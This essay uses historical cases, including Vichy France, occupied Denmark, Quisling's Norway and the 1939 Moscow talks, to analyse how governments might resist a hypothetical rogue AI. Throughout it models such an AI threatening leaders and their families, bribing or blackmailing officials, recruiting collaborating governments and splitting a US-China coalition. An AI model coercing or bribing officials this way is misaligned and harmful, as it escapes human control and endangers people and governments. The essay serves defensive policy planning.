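Leaders respond very differently to personal danger. In August 2021 Ashraf Ghani fled Afghanistan as the Taliban reached Kabul, and his government collapsed the same day. Six months later, Volodymyr Zelensky stayed in Kyiv as Russian troops approached and turned down an American offer to evacuate him. Fidel Castro survived at least eight CIA plots between 1960 and 1965, according to a US Senate investigation, without changing course. But the CIA wanted him dead and gave him no way to save himself by making concessions, and a threat can extract a concession only if the victim expects to be spared for making it.

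Private inducements have also broken up alliances. In 1668 England, the Dutch Republic and Sweden formed an alliance to restrain Louis XIV of France. Two years later, in the secret Treaty of Dover, Charles II of England agreed to attack the Dutch and declare himself a Catholic, and Louis promised him money that did not depend on Parliament. Three of the king's five leading ministers saw only a version without the religious clause. England went to war with the Dutch in 1672. Parliament grew suspicious and refused to keep funding the war, so Charles made peace early in 1674, nearly four years after the secret treaty, which Parliament had never seen.

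A leader's promise made under pressure may also be worth little to the adversary. Emperor Charles V captured Francis I of France in 1525 and released him the next year in return for a promise to hand over Burgundy. Once home, Francis declared that a promise made under duress did not bind him, and Burgundy's assembly refused to let the province leave France. But Francis had left two of his sons as hostages, and France had to pay two million gold crowns to get them back. An AI that could threaten a leader's family would likewise keep some power over the leader even after the leader reached safety.

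### What limits a private bargain

A leader who has to persuade colleagues can be harder to coerce. Suppose a country can settle only if three of five ministers agree, and each has a 30% chance of giving in to a personal threat, independently of the others. A majority would then give in about 16% of the time, compared with 30% for a single leader. But if each minister has a 60% chance of giving in, a majority would do so 68% of the time, making the committee slightly easier to coerce than one person. Requiring all five to agree would lower that 68% to about 8%, but it would also let one minister block a settlement that the country badly needed.

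The AI could also threaten all five at once, and ministers who saw a colleague die might all lose their nerve. In that case, shared authority mostly gains time. In February 1938 Hitler summoned the Austrian chancellor, Kurt Schuschnigg, to his house near Berchtesgaden and demanded that he put a Nazi sympathiser in charge of the police. Schuschnigg signed, but pointed out that only the president could appoint ministers. Hitler gave him three days, and the president reluctantly agreed. In March the president held out for hours before making the same man chancellor, and German troops crossed the border anyway.

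One group can also make the decisions in practice even where the constitution divides power. In July 1914, according to *Imperial Germany 1871-1918* (2008), the German military made the most important decisions with almost no regard for political considerations. If an emergency command answered the AI's demands before parliament or the cabinet learned of them, neither could block the answer.

Succession plans make killing a leader less useful to the AI. If a successor will carry on with the same policy, the killing achieves little except to warn the next leader. The successor should therefore be in a different place from the leader and already know about the threat. Under the Twenty-fifth Amendment to the American constitution, a president can temporarily transfer power to the vice president, as presidents have done for medical procedures. A president who had received a personal threat could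 do the same, though the vice president might be threatened next. A public statement that no official under such a threat may approve a settlement would help if the AI believed other officials would enforce it.

Secrecy matters most to an AI that is offering a leader something. In the first table, a leader offered power for life gets 97 by settling and 79 by resisting. If exposure would mean prison, a 9% chance of exposure makes resisting just as good. Governments could raise that chance by requiring at least two officials to be present whenever a leader communicates with the AI, and by protecting people who report a breach. But the AI could then blackmail a leader who had already made a deal by threatening to reveal it. Exposure would also deter leaders much less if the AI could keep them in power despite public anger.

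Other states could protect a leader directly, by housing the leader's family somewhere secure or by granting asylum to a leader who resigned rather than give in. Small governments would benefit most, because their leaders can seldom afford the security an American president has. If the threatened country has large data centres, providing a few bodyguards and a safe house might be among the least expensive ways for its partners to help.

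There is little direct evidence on any of this. Goemans's data cover wars and crises between states and coups within them, not private bargains, and successful blackmail leaves few records. The leaders known to have resisted threats may be unusual, since those who gave in had reason to hide it. The officials in the Robot Insurgency exercises played as a team and had nothing of their own at risk. An exercise could test the problem better by giving each player a private message from the AI, with a personal reward or penalty attached, and recording how many told the others.

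## Governments that collaborate with the stronger power

A government collaborates when it works with a hostile power that dominates its country. This may last for years, whereas a leader who takes a private offer may leave office within days. Some ministers collaborate to protect the population from something worse. Others want to use the stronger power against their opponents at home, and a few share its aims. Most governments mix these motives. Under German occupation in the Second World War, protection was the main motive in Denmark until August 1943. Domestic politics was a major motive in Vichy France, and Vidkun Quisling in Norway wanted much of what Hitler wanted.

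### Denmark until August 1943

German troops entered Denmark early on 9 April 1940, and the government gave in that same morning. Germany promised to respect the country's independence, and the king, cabinet, parliament, courts and police carried on. Ministers hoped to spare Danes the war and to keep Danish Nazis out of power, and for three years they largely succeeded. Germany let Denmark hold a parliamentary election in March 1943, in which about 90% of voters took part and the Danish Nazi party won about 2% of the vote.

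The Danish government made substantial concessions in return. When Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, Danish police arrested communists at Germany's request, including members of parliament, and arrested more people than Germany had asked for. Parliament then violated the constitution by banning the Communist Party. That November, Denmark joined the Anti-Comintern Pact, Germany's alliance against communism.

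Strikes and sabotage spread in Denmark in the summer of 1943. On 28 August Germany demanded a ban on strikes and the death penalty for saboteurs. The Danish government refused and stopped governing the next day, while senior civil servants kept the ministries running.

The best evidence that the Danish government had protected people is what happened after it fell. It had always refused to discriminate against Danish Jews, and Germany had not forced it to. Within five weeks, German police tried to arrest them all. More than 7,000 escaped by boat to Sweden, and Germany deported fewer than 500. But the Germans also took over the camp where Denmark had interned its communists, and sent about 150 of them to the Stutthof concentration camp. The government had locked them up partly to satisfy Germany, which made them easy to seize once it could no longer protect them.

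Denmark also had advantages that its ministers had done little to create. It was small, the Nazis considered Danes racially akin to Germans, and Germany wanted its butter and bacon. Scherner and White report in *Paying for Hitler's War* that Denmark delivered about a tenth of its production to Germany, while France and the Netherlands each delivered between a third and a half of their industrial output. They add that Danish firms earned good profits during the occupation, and that Danes preferred not to discuss this afterwards.

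### Vichy France

The armistice of June 1940, which broke France's promise to Britain, left Marshal Pétain's government at Vichy with a free zone in the south and a civil administration that covered most of the country. On 10 July parliament gave Pétain full powers by 569 votes to 80. According to Jacobin's *How France's Vichy Regime Became Hitler's Willing Collaborators* (2020), Pétain and his circle saw the defeat as a chance to erase the legacy of the French Revolution and of the Popular Front, the left-wing government of the 1930s. They ended parliamentary democracy and dissolved the national trade unions. In October 1940 Vichy barred Jews from most public posts, and historians have found no German order for that law.

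In foreign policy, Vichy hoped for a peace treaty, the return of its prisoners of war, lower occupation charges and a respectable place in a German-run Europe. Occhino, Oosterlinck and White (2006), in *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II*, found that officials had these aims in mind even when they dealt with money. Yves Bouthillier, the finance minister, believed that an accommodating French government would be less of a burden than direct German rule. Yves Bréart de Boisanger, the governor of the Bank of France, said that on purely financial grounds he would soon have asked the government to suspend payments, but he did not because he wanted to reconcile the two countries.

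Germany charged France 400 million francs a day for the occupation, far more than it actually cost, and the German negotiator remarked that such sums could buy the whole of France. In May 1941 Admiral Darlan, then head of Pétain's government, agreed to let Germany use military facilities in Syria, Tunisia and West Africa. In return, Germany cut the charge to 300 million francs and promised to release several thousand prisoners with useful skills. The cut was a smaller concession than it looked, since Germany had not managed to spend all the money it was already receiving. In December 1942, when Germany needed money for its war in the east, it raised the charge to 500 million.

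Labour followed a similar course. In 1942 Germany demanded 150,000 skilled workers. Pierre Laval, who had returned to lead the government, proposed an exchange in which one prisoner would come home for every three workers who went to Germany. Hitler agreed to release 50,000. Too few workers volunteered, so Vichy passed a law in September that allowed it to conscript them, and in February 1943 it introduced two years' compulsory service for men born in 1920, 1921 and 1922. Occhino and colleagues give these figures:

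| Year | Payments to Germany as a share of French output | French prisoners of war in Germany | French civilian workers in Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 36.8% | 952,000 (September) | 49,000 |
| 1942 | 36.9% | 931,000 (November) | 135,000 |
| 1943 | 55.5% | 739,000 (autumn) | 649,000 |
| 1944 | 27.9% | 600,000 (August) | 655,000 |

The shares are somewhat too high, because official output leaves out the black market. The fall in the number of prisoners also overstates how many went home, since Germany reclassified roughly 200,000 of them as civilian workers. The payments totaled 111% of one year's pre-war output. Occhino and colleagues estimate that paying them required cutting consumption by 16% for twenty years.

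Germany deported about 75,000 Jews from France, and only a few thousand returned. French police made most of the arrests. In August 1942 Vichy handed over about 10,000 foreign Jews from the free zone, where there were no German troops to seize them. The Germans had asked only for adults, but Laval proposed that children under sixteen be deported as well.

### Was Vichy a shield?

At his trial in 1945, Pétain said that he had been France's shield while General de Gaulle, who continued the war from London, was its sword. Robert Aron's *History of Vichy* (1954) made a similar defence, distinguishing a good Vichy under Pétain, which secretly worked against Germany while appearing to cooperate, from a bad one under Laval. The American historian Robert Paxton overturned this account in *Vichy France* (1972). Using German records, he showed that Vichy kept proposing collaboration even though the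 Germans had little interest in France as a partner. He also found little sign that the French had lived better than people in occupied western countries that had no such government.

Later economic work mostly supports Paxton. *Currying Maximum Favor*, a Wilson Quarterly summary of the published version of research by Occhino and colleagues, reports that Vichy handed over more money and workers than the armistice required. French adults were down to about 1,500 calories a day, less than people received in Hungary, Bulgaria or Romania. The Netherlands had a German commissioner and a government in exile, yet it delivered much the same share of its industrial output as France did.

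Figures for the first year of occupation are worse for Vichy. Time reported the amounts that, according to a British minister speaking in Parliament, the occupied countries were paying. Divided by population, they come to about $95 a head in France, $42 in Belgium, $32 in Denmark and $29 in the Netherlands, though the minister distrusted the Dutch figure. Norway paid even more than France, about $107 a head, probably because Germany kept a large garrison there. Occhino and colleagues do cite one result in Vichy's favour, the political scientist Peter Liberman's finding that Germany exploited the Netherlands, Belgium and Norway at higher rates than France. Vichy's bargaining might explain the difference, but so might France's size and large farming population, which made the country harder to exploit.

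At first sight, the shield argument is strongest on the deportations. About three-quarters of the Jews in France survived, compared with about a quarter of those in the Netherlands. Vichy's defenders say that it gave up foreign Jews to save French ones. But France also had mountains, long borders with neutral countries, a countryside to hide in and many people willing to help. The free zone, which Vichy had obtained in the armistice, probably saved lives for two years.

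Vichy's refusals of some German demands weaken its defence. After bishops protested in late summer 1942, Laval told the Germans that he could not promise them more Jews on the same scale. In August 1943 he and Pétain refused to strip recently naturalised Jews of their citizenship, which would have exposed them to deportation. Germany had too few police in France to keep up the same pace without French help, and deportations slowed after both refusals. Vichy therefore had some power to protect people, but for most of 1942 it used its police to help deport them.

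Vichy also defied Germany at times. According to Simon Kitson's research, as described in Reviews in History, French counter-intelligence arrested about 2,000 German spies between 1940 and 1942 and executed several dozen. Pétain's government seems to have defended its authority over its territory more firmly than it defended many of the people living there.

### Quisling in Norway

Quisling led a small fascist party that had won about 2% of the vote in the 1930s. He met Hitler in December 1939 and encouraged Hitler's interest in Norway. On the evening of the invasion, 9 April 1940, he declared himself prime minister on the radio. King Haakon refused to appoint him and told his ministers that he would rather abdicate. The Germans dropped Quisling after six days because his claim to power was strengthening Norwegian resistance, and Hitler sent a German commissioner to rule the country.

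Quisling became head of a Norwegian government in February 1942, under the commissioner. He immediately tried to force the country's teachers into a Nazi association, but most refused. The police arrested more than a thousand of them and sent hundreds to forced labour in the far north, but the teachers held out and Quisling effectively gave up. That autumn, Norwegian police helped arrest the country's Jews. Germany deported about 770 of them, and fewer than 40 survived.

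Quisling wanted a peace treaty that would make Norway a sovereign partner in a league of Germanic nations, but Hitler would not discuss it until the war was over. A government that shares the stronger power's aims has little to bargain with, since it will help anyway. Quisling also had too few followers to deliver much help. After the war a Norwegian firing squad executed him.

### Studies of why people collaborated

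Nationalism fed resistance in Norway and the Netherlands, and many scholars expect it to do so generally. In *Nationalism, Collaboration, and Resistance*, Kocher, Lawrence and Monteiro (2018) argue that it can just as well lead to collaboration, because leaders attach it to other political goals. Their evidence is a detailed case study of France. Vichy's leaders were nationalists who could have fought on from the colonies in 1940 or changed sides later, but they did neither. The state of the war and competition between French parties kept nationalism from turning into general resistance. One country cannot show how common this is, but it does refute the view that nationalism always leads to resistance.

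An occupier might hope that people will resist less if their own government stays in place. Ferwerda and Miller (2014), in *Political Devolution and Resistance to Foreign Rule*, tested this by comparing French communes, the smallest units of local government, near the line between the German-occupied zone and the free zone. They reasoned that the line's exact course was locally arbitrary, so communes just either side of it should have been otherwise similar. They found less resistance on the Vichy (free zone) side.

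Kocher and Monteiro (2016), in *Lines of Demarcation*, object that the Germans drew the line with railways in mind, and that railways attracted sabotage. Their appendix compares the zones separately for communes with and without a double-track railway. In the 231 communes with one, average resistance was 0.70 in one zone and 0.92 in the other, a gap that chance could easily produce. In the 1,187 without one, the averages were 0.24 and 0.35, a difference just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. In both zones, communes on a double-track railway had nearly three times as much resistance as the others. The gap between the zones ran the same way in both groups, so Vichy rule may have had a small effect, but it would be much smaller than the effect of a double-track railway.

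In *Heroes and Villains*, Cagé, Dagorret and colleagues (2023) studied the influence of Pétain, who became a national hero in 1916 by commanding the defence of Verdun. The French army rotated its regiments through the battle, and 92 served under his direct command, while others came later under different generals. Regiments had originally recruited locally, so Cagé and colleagues could link each of about 35,000 municipalities to a regiment. They then counted the names from each place on a list of collaborators from 1944–45, which an earlier draft of the paper put at 95,314 people.

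Municipalities linked to Pétain's regiments had 7% to 9% more listed collaborators per head than similar ones in the same department. Before the First World War they had voted much like the others, but in 1919 their vote for the left was already 11.1% lower. In 1936, after Pétain opposed the Popular Front in a newspaper interview between the two rounds of the election, they swung about seven percentage points from left to right.

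French historians criticized both the study's use of regiments and its list of names. By 1916 casualties and replacements had thoroughly mixed the regiments. Of the young infantrymen from the Châteauroux recruiting district who had died by the end of that year, only 10% were serving in the town's own regiment. Cagé and colleagues answered that this mixing would make them underestimate the true effect. The origin of the list is also obscure, and it names only 9,403 people as members of one fascist party that probably had more than 40,000.

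Andrew Gelman's *Heroes and Villains* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, accepts that this may hold on average but points out that mixing also weakens the signal relative to the noise, so other differences between regions can hide it. With so few people on the list, a higher count in a region might only reflect more careful record-keeping. The voting results are more persuasive because they don't depend on the list. They suggest that people may follow a trusted figure towards a position they would otherwise have rejected, so an adversary that won over such a figure could gain some of their followers too.

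### What the adversary gains

Liberman (1996), in *Does Conquest Pay?*, concludes that a ruthless invader can repress opposition and compel a defeated industrial society to collaborate, although many scholars had assumed that nationalism would make a modern country too troublesome to exploit. His cases include German rule in Belgium and northern France in the First World War and in most of Europe in the Second, the French and Belgian occupation of the Ruhr in the 1920s, the Japanese empire, and Soviet trade with Eastern Europe. He argues that developed countries are easier to exploit in some respects, because people who depend on wages, ration cards and electricity are easier to coerce. He suggests that a conquered country is worth at least half as much economically to its conqueror as a committed ally.

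Liberman claims that conquering an industrial society can pay if the occupier is willing to be brutal, and the Second World War supports this. According to Scherner and White, funds from abroad covered a quarter to a third of Germany's war costs. Occhino and colleagues cite an estimate that Germany's revenue from occupied countries was worth 40% of its own taxes, and that 42% of this revenue came from France. The French share was therefore worth about a sixth of German taxes. In *Vassals can be good for you*, a sceptical review, Danchev asks whether conquest pays in Bosnia, Chechnya, Gaza or Sumatra. That is a fair question about war in general, but Liberman's claim is narrower.

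The states still fighting had to face the armies this money paid for. Collaboration also turned territory held by a former ally into another front. In June 1941, after German aircraft had used Syrian airfields, British and Free French troops invaded Syria and fought French soldiers loyal to Vichy for five weeks.

Germany also pointed to Denmark as an example of how smaller nations could expect to be treated if they cooperated. Denmark was small, so Germany gave up little by treating it well. An adversary negotiating with thirty governments might likewise treat one early collaborator very well so that the others would hear of it. Those governments should ask how much the adversary gives up by doing this before taking it as a sign of how they would be treated.

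### Rival governments

A collaborating government can also claim to speak for the country. Norway's parliament made this harder for Quisling on the day of the invasion, when it authorised the king's government to protect the country's interests, abroad if necessary. From London, that government controlled about a thousand merchant ships, which carried supplies for the Allies and whose earnings paid for most of its expenses. No Allied state recognised Quisling, although he held the capital.

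France was in the opposite position. The government with the better legal claim, Pétain's Vichy regime, was helping Germany. Parliament had voted for Pétain, while de Gaulle had been a junior minister for less than two weeks. Porch's *Resistance and Liberation* describes de Gaulle's attempt to recover French honour inside the Allied camp as an "offshore crusade". Most of the colonies stayed with Vichy at first, and the United States kept diplomats there until November 1942. The Allies had to deal with two rival French authorities for four years, and did not formally recognise de Gaulle's government until October 1944.

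Denmark had no government in exile, but its envoy in Washington, Henrik Kauffmann, played part of that role. In April 1941 he signed an agreement that let the United States build bases in Greenland. Copenhagen dismissed him and accused him of treason, but the Americans ignored this because they considered the Danish government to be under duress.

A government in exile cannot control what officials do at home. *Initial Choices and Conditions* recounts that in 1937–38 the Dutch cabinet adopted guidelines telling officials to stay at their posts under occupation as long as this helped the population more than the enemy. The ministers fled to London in May 1940, and the officials who stayed had to judge for themselves whether they were still meeting that condition. Many judged each German request more tolerable than being replaced by Dutch Nazis. Dutch officials registered the country's Jews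 with great care, and the register helped the Germans deport them.

States preparing for a rogue AI could copy Norway and name in advance the people who would represent a country if its capital came under the AI's influence. They could also agree not to recognise transfers of territory, money or data centres that a coerced government approved. But exiles would need a refuge, and an adversary that operates through networks may leave no place as clearly beyond its reach as London was behind the Channel and the Royal Navy. It may also be hard to tell when a capital has fallen, because there would be no foreign troops in the streets.

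### Would an AI need collaborators?

Germany tolerated the Danish government and Vichy because they saved it much trouble. The Wilson Quarterly reports that until 1943 fewer than 40,000 German occupation officers, many of them over-age or unfit, administered the whole of France. Suppose an occupier can take 100 a year from a country. Governing it directly costs 40, and governing it through a local administration costs 10. The collaborators are then worth 30 a year to the occupier, which would make concessions worth up to that much to keep them. If an AI could run the tax offices, railways and police files itself for 15, the collaborators would be worth only 5 a year to it.

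In Shulman's scenario, a rogue AI needs workers and physical infrastructure at first, so during that time a host government could bargain by threatening to cut the power or send the workers home. This kind of need influenced German policy in France, where Albert Speer, the munitions minister, protected workers in selected factories from the labour draft because he needed them where they were. Once an AI had enough robots and power stations of its own, the host would have nothing left to withhold. The Tlaxcalans, who had helped Cortés, similarly lost most of their privileges as their numbers fell. The Spaniards still needed native labour, whereas an AI might by then have no need for human labour.

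Withdrawing cooperation is also a weak threat if other people will carry on without the ministers. When the Danish cabinet stopped governing, civil servants kept the country running and food continued to reach Germany. In the example, an occupier that expects this will concede much less than 30. To make its threat credible, a host government would have to make sure that its engineers and officials stopped work too, or that the equipment stopped without them, before the AI knew how to operate everything.

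Governments would probably have the same motives for collaborating with a rogue AI as with a stronger state. A government might host the AI because it feared an attack, or because the AI could help it monitor and defeat the opposition. Few governments would share the AI's aims, since they could hardly know them, but some people would welcome its rule, and the AI could promote them as Germany promoted Quisling. The coalition would need to treat these governments differently, because one that wants protection might leave the AI if its neighbours could defend it, while one that is using the AI against its own citizens would probably refuse an offer of defence.

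Vichy France suggests that one way to tell whether a government is collaborating only to protect its people is to look at what it gives without being asked. A government with only that aim has reason to delay, interpret demands narrowly and hand over as little as it can. A frightened government may still volunteer something small in the hope of avoiding a larger demand, as Denmark did when it arrested extra communists. But a law that the stronger power never requested, aimed at people the government already disliked, is hard to explain as protection.

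## Rivals joining against a common enemy

A government that refuses to settle with a stronger power or work for it needs partners, and the most useful one may be a state it distrusts. A coalition against a rogue AI would probably need both the United States and China, which have the most advanced AI industries and see each other as their main competitor. Rivals have sometimes joined forces against a common enemy and sometimes each left the fighting to the other.

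### Balancing and buck-passing

States balance when they arm or form alliances against a danger. In *The Origins of Alliances*, Stephen Walt (1987) argued that they balance against threats rather than simply against power. He argued that a state looks more threatening if it has greater resources, is closer, has forces better suited to attack, or seems to have more aggressive intentions. This explains why most of western Europe allied with the United States after 1945, although the Soviet Union was weaker. Walt's main evidence came from alliances in the Middle East between 1955 and 1979. He found balancing far more common than bandwagoning, which means joining the threatening side. Weak states with no available allies were more likely to bandwagon, especially if they thought they could appease the threatening power.

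A rogue AI could reach any country with a network connection, and it might have powerful means of attack. But it could appear friendly to one government and threatening to another, so governments might disagree about its intentions even if they agreed about its power.

Agreeing on the threat may not be enough either. Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, argue that the European powers rushed to war beside their allies in 1914 because their leaders believed that attackers had the advantage. An ally left to fight alone might fall within weeks. In the 1930s, they argue, leaders believed that defenders had the advantage, so each left others to stop Germany, expecting them to hold out for a long time. A government that thinks its own networks are secure and its rival's defences are strong may likewise leave its rival to deal with a rogue AI.

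Buck-passing differs from ordinary free-riding because a rival may welcome its partner's losses. In the first two-state example, joint resistance is worth 10 to each state, settling alone 6, settling together 4 and resisting alone 0. Suppose each state subtracts some fraction of the other's payoff from its own because it fears a stronger rival.

| Fraction of the rival's result subtracted | Value of the AI's deals | Joint resistance | Settling alone | Chance of the other resisting at which resistance pays |
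|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | As offered | 10 | 6 | 50% or more |
| 0.2 | As offered | 8 | 6 | 69% or more |
| 0.5 | As offered | 5 | 6 | None |
| 0.5 | Half | 5 | 3 | 56% or more |

Once the fraction passes 0.4, rivalry alone turns the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. In the last row, the states are just as hostile to each other, but they are back in an assurance game because they expect the AI's deals to be worth only half of what it offers.

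Randall Schweller's *Unanswered Threats* (2004) uses domestic politics to explain why states often balance against threats too little or too late. A government needs its political elite to agree that a danger exists and on what to do about it, enough support to survive the taxes and sacrifices that follow, and a society that is not too divided to bear them. Schweller thought that divided countries, such as France in the 1930s, tend to respond weakly even to threats that look obvious in hindsight. By this account, two governments could both have good reason to join forces and still fail to do so because one of them could not win its legislature's support.

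### The Moscow talks of 1939

After Germany occupied Prague in March 1939, Britain and France guaranteed Poland, which they could not defend without Soviet help. On 17 April the Soviet foreign minister, Maxim Litvinov, proposed a three-way alliance that would also protect the states between the Baltic and the Black Sea. Britain took three weeks to reply and did not accept the idea of a full alliance until late May. By then Stalin had replaced Litvinov with Vyacheslav Molotov. Chamberlain deeply distrusted the Soviet Union, and many in his party thought communism was as dangerous as Nazism. He hoped the prospect of an alliance would deter Hitler without Britain having to rely on one.

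The negotiators spent much of the summer on "indirect aggression". The Soviets wanted the right to act if one of the Baltic states moved towards Germany, even if Germany had not invaded it. The British thought this would let Moscow occupy those countries whenever it liked, and the Soviet annexations of 1940 suggest the British were right to worry.

Military talks began in Moscow on 12 August. The British and French delegates had come by slow merchant ship, and the British leader, Admiral Drax, arrived without written authority to sign anything. The Soviets said they could field 120 infantry divisions, while Britain could send only about half a dozen to the continent at first. Marshal Voroshilov, who led the Soviet side, asked whether his troops could cross Poland and Romania to reach the Germans. Poland refused because it feared the Soviet troops would never leave. The western delegates could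 not promise passage without Polish consent, and the talks stalled.

On 23 August, nine days before the German invasion of Poland, Germany and the Soviet Union signed a non-aggression pact. A secret protocol put eastern Poland, Latvia, Estonia, Finland and the Romanian province of Bessarabia in the Soviet sphere of influence. Hitler could offer Stalin territory at once and a chance to stay out of a terrible war, whereas the British and French offer would have brought him into it early. Stalin did not have to trust Hitler much, since the Red Army could occupy most of the territory itself.

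The British guarantee had also weakened Stalin's reasons for joining. Britain and France had already promised to fight if Germany attacked Poland, so he could expect them to fight whether or not he helped. In September he told Georgi Dimitrov, the head of the Communist International, that he had no objection to the two capitalist camps weakening each other. A state that promises to fight a rogue AI whatever others do may reassure a nervous ally but likewise give a rival a reason to wait.

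Stalin, like almost everyone else, expected a long war in the west, but France fell in six weeks. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union supplied Germany with grain, oil and metals. When Germany invaded on 22 June 1941, there was no front in western Europe to divide its army. Historians still argue about whether the 22 months Stalin gained were worth it. He moved his border west and built more weapons, but Germany gained far more in the same period.

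### The alliance of 1941–45

On the evening of the invasion, Churchill, who had opposed communism all his life, promised on the radio to help the Soviet Union. On 12 July the two countries signed an agreement to help each other and not to make a separate peace. Neither government trusted the other much more than it had in 1939. The main change was that Hitler intended to destroy the Soviet state and enslave much of its population, so he had nothing acceptable to offer Stalin. Britain had been fighting without a major European ally for a year and badly needed one.

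The United States sent supplies under Lend-Lease, a programme that Congress had approved in March 1941 to give or lend war materials to countries fighting the Axis. Of about 50 billion dollars in aid, Britain and its empire received about 31 billion and the Soviet Union about 11 billion. American shipments to the Soviet Union came to about 17.5 million long tons:

| Year | Shipments (millions of long tons) | Share of the total |
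|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 0.4 | 2% |
| 1942 | 2.5 | 14% |
| 1943 | 4.8 | 27% |
| 1944 | 6.2 | 36% |
| 1945 | 3.7 | 21% |

American supplies to the Soviet Union included some 400,000 trucks and jeeps, 14,000 aircraft, nearly 2,000 locomotives and more than 4 million tons of food. Only about a sixth of the total left before 1943, so these supplies cannot explain how the Red Army survived the first winter. They did more to help it advance quickly later, since it moved on American trucks. Nearly half of the tonnage crossed the Pacific in Soviet ships, which Japan let pass because it had a neutrality pact with Moscow. The United States was therefore supplying an ally that stayed at peace with Japan, an enemy of the United States, until August 1945.

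This aid required little trust, because the Soviets could count the trucks as they arrived and the Americans could stop sending them at any time. Neither side had to put its forces under the other's command or share many secrets, and American officers in Moscow complained that the Soviets told them very little.

The dispute over a second front was harder to settle because it concerned a promise about the future. Stalin wanted an invasion of western Europe to draw German divisions away from the Soviet front. In June 1942 the Allies jointly announced a full understanding on the urgent task of creating a second front that year. But Churchill had given Molotov a note saying he could make no promise, and in August he had to tell Stalin in person that there would be no landing in France in 1942. The western Allies landed in North Africa that November instead, and in the spring of 1943 they postponed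 the invasion of France again, to 1944. Stalin protested bitterly and recalled his ambassadors from London and Washington.

Stalin could easily suspect his allies of passing the buck. More than eight million Soviet military personnel died in the war, compared with fewer than one million from Britain and the United States combined. But Britain and the United States also had good military reasons for delaying the invasion of France, including a shortage of landing craft and the German submarine campaign in the Atlantic. It can be hard for a state to tell whether an ally is not yet ready to attack or is waiting for its partners to wear down the enemy.

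Each side also feared that the other would make a separate peace. Stalin suspected that Rudolf Hess, Hitler's deputy, had flown to Scotland in May 1941 to arrange one with Britain. In January 1944 *Pravda* printed a rumour that British officials had met the German foreign minister to discuss terms. Western officials worried about reports that German and Soviet agents had been in contact in Stockholm in 1943, and historians disagree about whether Stalin authorised the contacts. These suspicions persisted despite the pledge of 1942 and the demand for unconditional surrender. The alliance survived partly because Hitler showed no interest in a compromise that either side could have accepted.

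The disputes eased once the partners could see one another's efforts. At Tehran in late 1943, the western leaders committed to invading France the following spring, and Stalin promised an offensive at about the same time. The Allies landed in Normandy on 6 June 1944, and the Red Army attacked in Belarus less than three weeks later. Stalin also promised to enter the war against Japan within three months of Germany's defeat. He did so exactly three months after it, and gained territory by keeping that promise. Four years of successful cooperation did not end the rivalry, and the same governments were soon quarrelling over Poland and Germany.

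### Nationalists and Communists in China

The Chinese Nationalists and Communists had a much worse alliance against Japan. The Nationalist leader, Chiang Kai-shek, had turned on his Communist partners in 1927, killing thousands, and spent most of the next decade trying to destroy them. He thought China should defeat the Communists before confronting Japan, which had occupied Manchuria in 1931. In December 1936, two of his generals, who wanted to fight Japan first, seized him at Xi'an. He was released after two weeks and suspended the campaign against the Communists.

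Japan launched a full-scale invasion of China in July 1937. The Communists put the Red Army nominally under Chiang's command, and his government gave them money and recognition. The Red Army's main force became the Eighth Route Army, and Communist forces in the south formed the New Fourth Army. Communist and government troops both fought the Japanese in northern China that autumn, but the Communists kept their own officers and territory, and soon began organising the countryside behind Japanese lines.

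Their success there alarmed Chiang. By 1939 Nationalist troops were blockading the main Communist base and the two armies were clashing in several provinces. In late 1940 Chiang ordered the New Fourth Army to move north of the Yangtze. In January 1941 Nationalist forces surrounded its headquarters column of about 9,000 and killed or captured most of it. Chiang dissolved the army and stopped paying the Communist forces, but the Communists rebuilt the army under their own authority.

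Neither the Nationalists nor the Communists formally ended the united front or joined Japan, although Wang Jingwei, a senior Nationalist, left in 1938 and later headed a government under Japanese protection. But after the United States entered the war in December 1941, both sides could expect the Americans to defeat Japan, so they had more reason to save their troops to fight each other. By 1945 the Communists claimed about 900,000 regular soldiers, many times their strength in 1937. Full civil war resumed in 1946, and the Communists won in 1949.

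The Soviet and western armies fought hundreds of miles apart for most of the war and did not meet until April 1945. The Chinese Nationalists and Communists were competing for the same villages, so any ground one took from Japan might later help it defeat the other.

### Which conditions a rogue AI would meet

The most important difference between 1939 and 1941 was whether the enemy was willing to make a deal. Stalin joined Hitler in 1939, when Hitler had something to offer, and fought him in 1941, when Hitler no longer did. The Chinese front lasted longer than the hatred between its members would suggest, partly because Japan's terms were so harsh. A rogue AI that made generous offers would resemble Hitler in August 1939. Its offers could put the United States and China in the third row of the first table, and only a shared belief that its promises were worthless might move them to the fourth.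 Either government could strengthen that belief in the other by sharing evidence of promises the AI had broken. The other would have to check the evidence, because a rival would have an interest in forging it.

Both alliances also formed after an invasion had made the danger undeniable. By the end of 1941 the Soviet Union had lost millions of soldiers and much of its industrial territory, and it survived because it had enough land and people to keep fighting. A state might not recover from a comparable defeat by an AI. Waiting until everybody sees the danger could therefore be too late, and earlier evidence, such as an AI escape that was contained, would have to persuade rivals to unite.

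The partners also need ways to help each other that don't require much trust. They could share warnings that the receiver can check, or cut the power to a data centre while the partner's inspectors watch. Software is harder to share, because a tool that finds copies of the AI on Chinese networks could also spy on them, and neither government would want to run the other's code. Money, spare electrical equipment and medical supplies would be safer to give.

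### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have so far agreed mainly to talk. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* compares this commitment with later ones. The promise was narrow and easy for both governments to make, since each already had strong reasons to keep nuclear decisions away from machines.

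After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September. The two sides kept chip export controls out of that discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

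The leaders approved the proposal in Washington later that week. The American fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), describes a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, a further exchange by November, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese text, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), calls the technology AI but has the same three elements, so the substance of the agreement is well established.

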